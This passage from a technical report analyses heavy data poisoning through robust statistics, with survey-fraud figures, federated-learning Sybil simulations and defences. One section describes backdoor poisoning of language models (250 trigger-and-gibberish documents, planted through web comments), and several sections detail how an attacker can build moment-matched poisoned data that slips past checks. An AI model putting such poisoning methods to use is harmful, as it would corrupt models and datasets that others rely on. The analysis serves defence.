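### What the hard settings share

The table leaves out constant factors. For clusters, it gives the required separation instead of the error.

| Setting | Possible in principle | Reached efficiently | Size of the gap |
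|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian good data, arbitrary bad data | Error √log(1/α) | Error (1/α)^s for any fixed s > 0 | Exponent of d of order log(1/α) at the optimal error |
| Good data with bounded covariance | Error α^(−1/2) | Error α^(−1/2) | None |
| K clusters with unit covariance | Separation √log K | Separation (log K)^(1/2 + c) for any fixed c > 0 | Almost none |
| K clusters with unknown covariance, variance at most 1 | Separation √log K | Separation K^s for any fixed s > 0 | Exponent of d of order 1/s at separation K^s |
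| Linear regression with noise σ | Error about σ/α | No known algorithm polynomial in both d and 1/α for error 1/4 | Exponent of d between order 1/√α and order 1/α⁴ |
| Gaussian data with deletions | Any error ε > 0 | Any error ε > 0 if α and ε are fixed | Exponent of d about log²(1/α)/ε² |

In all the hard settings, the low moments of the data can look Gaussian while the quantity of interest changes. Something has to offset the change: bad points that are slightly too concentrated, clusters of unknown width, points that fill the space around a slab, or selective deletions. Clusters of known unit variance can't offset it, because moving one always changes the variance of the data.

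The best possible answer must also depend on information that is not in the low moments. If the good data are assumed only to have bounded covariance, an adversary can create a displacement of order α^(−1/2) that can't be detected from the variance, but no algorithm could guarantee a smaller error. There is a gap only when stronger assumptions about the good data make a better answer possible and the adversary can still match the low moments.

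## What the gap means for defending against heavy data poisoning

### Where attackers can supply most of the data

The lower bounds matter to a defender only when genuine data are a minority. This can happen when anyone can contribute repeatedly at almost no cost, as with product reviews or crowdsourced labels on a site with free accounts.

Online surveys offer the clearest figures. In *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses*, McDuff, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a survey of people with Long COVID that offered a gift card worth 40 Canadian dollars. It drew fraudulent responses within a day, and the team kept 798 of 4,663 responses to the first questionnaire, or 17%. *Public Concern About Monitoring Twitter Users and Their Conversations* reports that 540 of 704 responses from Twitter were fraudulent and another 70 failed attention checks, which left 13%. According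 to *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud*, a review of 36 online studies found that the usable share of responses had fallen from 75% to 10%. These figures show that α can be 0.1 or 0.2 in practice, but they may not be typical, because researchers who suffer heavy fraud may be more likely to write about it.

Federated learning has the same weakness. Participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server, which combines them. In a Sybil attack, one adversary registers many fake participants. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) simulated ten hospitals training a model to predict deaths in hospital. They measured the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, which is 0.5 for random guessing.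 When five fake hospitals joined and all sent the same random update, taking the median of each parameter kept this probability at 0.89. With ten fake hospitals, half of the total, it fell to 0.50.

### Language models are a different case

Attackers can poison a language model with a tiny share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

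The list-decoding bounds do not apply to this case because they assume that α is below one half, and here it is above 0.99999. They also concern an estimate that is wrong overall, whereas a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Poisoning 0.00016% of a dataset could hardly move a robust estimate of a mean, but it can still make the dataset unsafe for training a language model.

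Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it would be to get such documents into a training set through public comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. About 72% of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. At these rates, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which could be automated. Further training on clean conversations weakened the effect. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of an implanted preference for one company over another, and models with 709 million kept less than 15%.

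The poisoned share does affect general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models the loss of quality on clean text as a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that depends on the model's size and training time. But neither result requires the attacker to control most of the data.

### What the gap costs at d = 1,000

Suppose a defender wants to estimate the mean of Gaussian data in d = 1,000 dimensions and checks every moment up to order k. The table shows how far an attacker can shift the good data without changing any of those moments, calculated from the exact moment-matching condition for the hard instance. Checking moments of order k takes roughly d^(k/2) samples, ignoring constants and the dependence on α.

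| α | Hidden from order 2 | Hidden from order 4 | Hidden from order 6 | Best possible order of error, √ln(1/α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| **Samples, d^(k/2)** | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | |

The order-2 column is close to α^(−1/2), the error of the fast second-moment algorithms. It is about twice the best possible order of error when 10% of the data are good, and twelve times when 0.1% are. At 0.1%, fourth moments would reduce the hidden displacement by a factor of five with about a million samples, or 4 gigabytes at four bytes per coordinate. Sixth moments would reduce the displacement further, to 3.8, but would need about a billion samples, or 4 terabytes.

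These figures are only a rough guide because the theorems leave their constants unspecified. The last column gives a growth rate, so an entry for order 6 can be smaller than the last-column entry in the same row. At α = 0.1, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove an error bound of 5.6 for their exponential-time search, twice the displacement that a check of the variance can miss. The constants could therefore erase the gap at 10% good data. At 0.1%, the bound is 8.1 and the variance check can miss a displacement of 31.6, so some of the gap remains even with this loose constant. The computational lower bounds hold only for large enough d and give no specific guarantee at d = 1,000.

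### A pool that passes every low-order check

A dataset can be unsafe even when its averages, variances and correlations all look normal. The hard instance passes all of these checks, but at α = 0.01 its average can lie 9.9 standard deviations from the true mean.

Passing still limits the damage. When the moments up to a given order match, the hidden displacement in the table for that order is also the largest possible distance between the pool's average and μ. To use this limit, the defender needs a trustworthy lower bound on α, because overestimating α makes the limit too small. Sampling error also matters, because a finite dataset never matches the moments exactly.

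Checks that don't use moments also miss some attacks. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, gives little weight to participants whose updates are too similar. In a simulation by Tertulino and colleagues, the score stayed at 0.89 with FoolsGold even when 60% of participants were fakes sending identical updates. With only five fakes, each adding independent noise to its update, the score fell to 0.46. The honest hospitals' updates were now more alike than the fakes', so FoolsGold gave little weight to the honest ones. Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours, failed against ten identical fakes but resisted ten noisy ones. An attacker who knows which check is in use can choose the noise accordingly.

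### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs little computing power to build the hard instance. The attacker chooses the secret direction v and so doesn't have to search for it. In the explicit construction by Diakonikolas and colleagues, the attacker can produce the bad points by drawing Gaussian points and discarding about half of them using a simple rule.

The attacker needs to know the covariance of the good data, roughly where their mean is, and what share of the pool it will control. Suppose it expects α = 0.01 and hides a displacement of 9.9, but the true share of good data turns out to be 0.02. The variance along v is then almost 2 instead of 1, which a defender would notice. A smaller displacement leaves more room for error. With a displacement of 3, the same mistake raises the variance by only 0.09. This increase would not stand out, because in a clean sample of 100,000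 points in 1,000 dimensions, chance alone raises the largest variance in any direction to about 1.21.

For a dataset of that size, the attacker may not need to match moments. If it draws all the bad points from a unit Gaussian centred m units from μ, the variance rises by about αm². By random-matrix theory, a rise smaller than about √(d/n) does not detectably change the largest sample variance. With α = 0.01, this simple attack can hide a displacement of about 3 among 100,000 points, or about 1 among ten million. The attacker needs to match moments only when the defender has a lot of data or the attacker wants a large displacement.

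The mean is harder for an attacker to learn. When d = 1,000, an attacker who estimates μ from ten genuine points will typically be off by 10 units. At α = 0.01, this error alone adds about 1 to the variance in the direction of the error. With 1,000 genuine points, the error shrinks to one unit and adds only 0.01. But a defender with the same 1,000 points could average them and ignore the pool. The attack therefore works best when the attacker has better access to genuine data than the defender. This is possible in federated learning, where every participant receives the current model. In the hospital simulation, the most damaging fake participants trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed. When they made up half of the participants, they defeated every robust rule the researchers tried.

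The attacker must supply 99 bad points for every good one to reach α = 0.01, and 999 to reach 0.001. An attacker who controls 60% of the pool can create a displacement of at most 0.95 without it showing up in the variance.

Finally, the attacker has to keep v secret. An attacker who wants a particular outcome, such as a higher estimate for one product, may have only a few useful directions, and the defender can project the data onto each of them and look at the tails. With α = 0.01 and a displacement of 3.4, about five in 10,000 points would lie more than 5 units out along v, where a clean sample would have essentially none. The attacker can respond by tilting v 60 degrees away from the target direction. This halves the displacement along the target but cuts the expected number of good points more than 5 units out in that direction from five to about 0.05 per 10,000 points.

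### Ordinary attackers

Defenders can infer little from worst-case hardness about the attacks they usually face. All 540 fraudulent respondents in *Public Concern About Monitoring Twitter Users and Their Conversations* claimed to be 22 years old. Their responses arrived 5 to 10 minutes apart, from email addresses that combined an English word with a few random letters. Spreadsheet filters were enough to find them, even though most of the responses in the pool were bad.

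McDuff and colleagues also used simple rules to remove responses that shared start and end times, came from patterned email addresses, or took less than 20 minutes. The lower bounds don't account for these clues because they apply to learners that see only the points. People who commit fraud for a gift card have little reason to match the fourth moments of the honest answers, but they often leave traces in timestamps and email addresses.

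The rules still made mistakes. When the team turned its manual review into code, it found 35 probably genuine participants whom the manual review had rejected. The team could not independently confirm who was real, so the 17% figure depends on the rules.

Such clues may also be temporary. *AI-powered fraud and the erosion of online survey integrity* reviewed 48 articles from 2015 to 2023 and concluded that image puzzles, hidden questions, location checks and attention checks were becoming less reliable or obsolete. In some studies, fraudsters adapted while the survey was still running. The worst case becomes more relevant as fraudsters get better at imitating honest respondents. However, none of these reports describes anyone deliberately matching high moments.

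Some federated learning defences have reportedly succeeded against a malicious majority. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *FedLAD* that their defence kept the success rate of targeted attacks low with 20% to 80% malicious participants. They claim high model accuracy only up to 50%, however, so blocking the attacker's goal did not always preserve a useful model. Because such results concern only the attacks tested, they neither contradict the lower bounds nor guarantee protection against an attacker who studies the defence.

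### What more computing power buys

A defender with more computing power can check higher moments, and the benefit is large when good data are very scarce. Checking all fourth moments at d = 1,000 involves a matrix with about 500,000 rows, which takes 2 terabytes to store at eight bytes per entry. A large organisation could do this. The matrix for sixth moments has 167 million rows and would take more than 200 petabytes, though iterative methods can work from the data without storing the matrix.

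The supply of data is a harder limit, because more computing power cannot expand a survey from 4,663 responses to a million. Collecting more responses through the same open channel also gives the attacker more chances to add bad ones, so the defender has to hope that α does not fall.

For many purposes, removing the computational gap would only improve the answer from useless to poor, because even unlimited computing power leaves a large error. At α = 0.001, the defender would have a list of around 1,000 candidates and could not identify the best one from the pool alone. Even the best candidate may describe a population that overlaps little with the real one.

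### A few trusted samples

Suppose the defender also has a few points that are certainly genuine, a setting called semi-verified learning. The defender runs a list-decoding algorithm on the untrusted pool and uses the trusted points to pick a candidate from the resulting list.

One simple rule is to choose the candidate closest to the average of the trusted points. With ten trusted points and d = 1,000, that average is about 10 units from μ. But its error is spread over 1,000 directions, and very little of it lies along the lines between candidates. If the list has 100 candidates, the chosen one is at most 2.2 units farther from μ than the best one, with probability at least 95%. This bound assumes that the algorithm produced the list without using the trusted points.

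A corollary by Chen and colleagues covers smaller errors. Their method needs on the order of log²(1/α)/ε⁴ trusted points to reach error ε, regardless of d. Averaging trusted points alone requires about d/ε² points. The table compares the two for α = 0.01 and d = 1,000, with all constants set to 1.

| Target error ε | Trusted points with the untrusted pool | Trusted points alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 |
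| 0.5 | 340 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 212,000 | 100,000 |

The pool saves trusted points only when ε is larger than about log(1/α)/√d, which is 0.15 here. For smaller errors, the corollary requires more trusted points than simple averaging does. It also requires an enormous pool, since the part of the sample size that depends on d is already more than 10⁶³ at ε = 1, under the same assumption about constants. The corollary shows that a small trusted set can be enough in principle, but in practice a defender would have to start from a coarser list.

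A coarse list is also useful only if its best candidate is more accurate than the average of the trusted points. At α = 0.01 and d = 1,000, the average of ten trusted points is as accurate as the best candidate from a second-moment method. With about 220 trusted points, the average matches the best possible order of error, and the defender can discard the pool. So in this example, about 200 more trusted points close the entire gap between fast algorithms and unlimited computation. That number grows in proportion to d and is more than 200,000 for d = 1,000,000. Using trusted points to choose from a list is therefore most valuable when d is large and verification is expensive.

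The trusted points must also represent the population. FLTrust, a federated-learning defence from 2021, scores each participant's update against a small clean dataset on the server and can tolerate a malicious majority. *FedGuard* (2025) describes defences that use a small clean validation set to filter out malicious participants. Tertulino and colleagues object that in healthcare the server would have to hold representative patient records, which hospitals use federated learning to avoid.

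### Data grouped by source

Knowing which points came from the same contributor can reduce the error without any trusted data. Suppose an α-fraction of contributors are honest and each supplies b independent points from N(μ, I). The average of an honest contributor's points has standard deviation 1/√b in every direction, compared with 1 for a single point. If the defender replaces each contributor's points with their average, the problem has the same form, but every error is smaller by a factor of √b.

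With α = 0.01 and 100 points per contributor, the second-moment error falls from about 10 units to about 1, less than half the best possible order of error for ungrouped data. This does not contradict the limits on ungrouped data, because an adversary can no longer mix its own points into an honest contributor's batch. However, the method needs many contributors. Fast second-moment algorithms require on the order of d/α points, which here means 100,000 contributors and ten million individual samples. The batch method of Das and colleagues uses the same kind of grouping to make regression tractable.

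Differences between real contributors limit the improvement. In the hospital simulation, death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5% in one division of the records. Averaging more patients from one hospital improves the estimate for that hospital but does not remove its difference from the others. Once these differences exceed the sampling noise, a larger b no longer helps.

### Limits on what each party can contribute

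Capping how many records each user can contribute changes what α measures. Suppose 1,000 honest users submit ten records each and one adversary submits 90,000, so that only 10% of the records are genuine. If the defender keeps at most ten records per user, the genuine share rises to 99.9%, and ordinary robust methods apply.

The cap fails if the adversary can open 9,000 accounts, so it needs some control over identities. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) mentions limits on how many new participants can join each round. For open surveys, *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys* warns that screening will not prevent contamination without verified contact lists or another way to validate participants. McDuff and colleagues recommend recruiting through community leaders, keeping links out of public social media groups and not advertising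 payments.

Even imperfect identity checks help. At α = 0.001, blocking 99.1% of the fake contributions raises α to about 0.1. The largest displacement that a variance check can miss then falls from 31.6 to 2.8. Without the blocking, using sixth moments would reduce it only to 3.8 and would require about a billion samples. Blocking slightly more than 99.9% would make genuine data the majority, and the defender could then return a single estimate instead of a list.

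In the hospital simulation, the server accepted updates only from hospitals with a credential from a recognised authority. The check rejected every fake hospital, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack, even when 60% of the hospitals trying to take part were fake. This defence relied on an honest authority that could tell real hospitals from fake ones.

Accredited hospitals can still be dishonest. When the two largest trained on reversed outcomes, the score fell to 0.41 with ordinary averaging. Using the median of each parameter instead of the average brought the score back to 0.89, because the credential check had kept dishonest hospitals in the minority.
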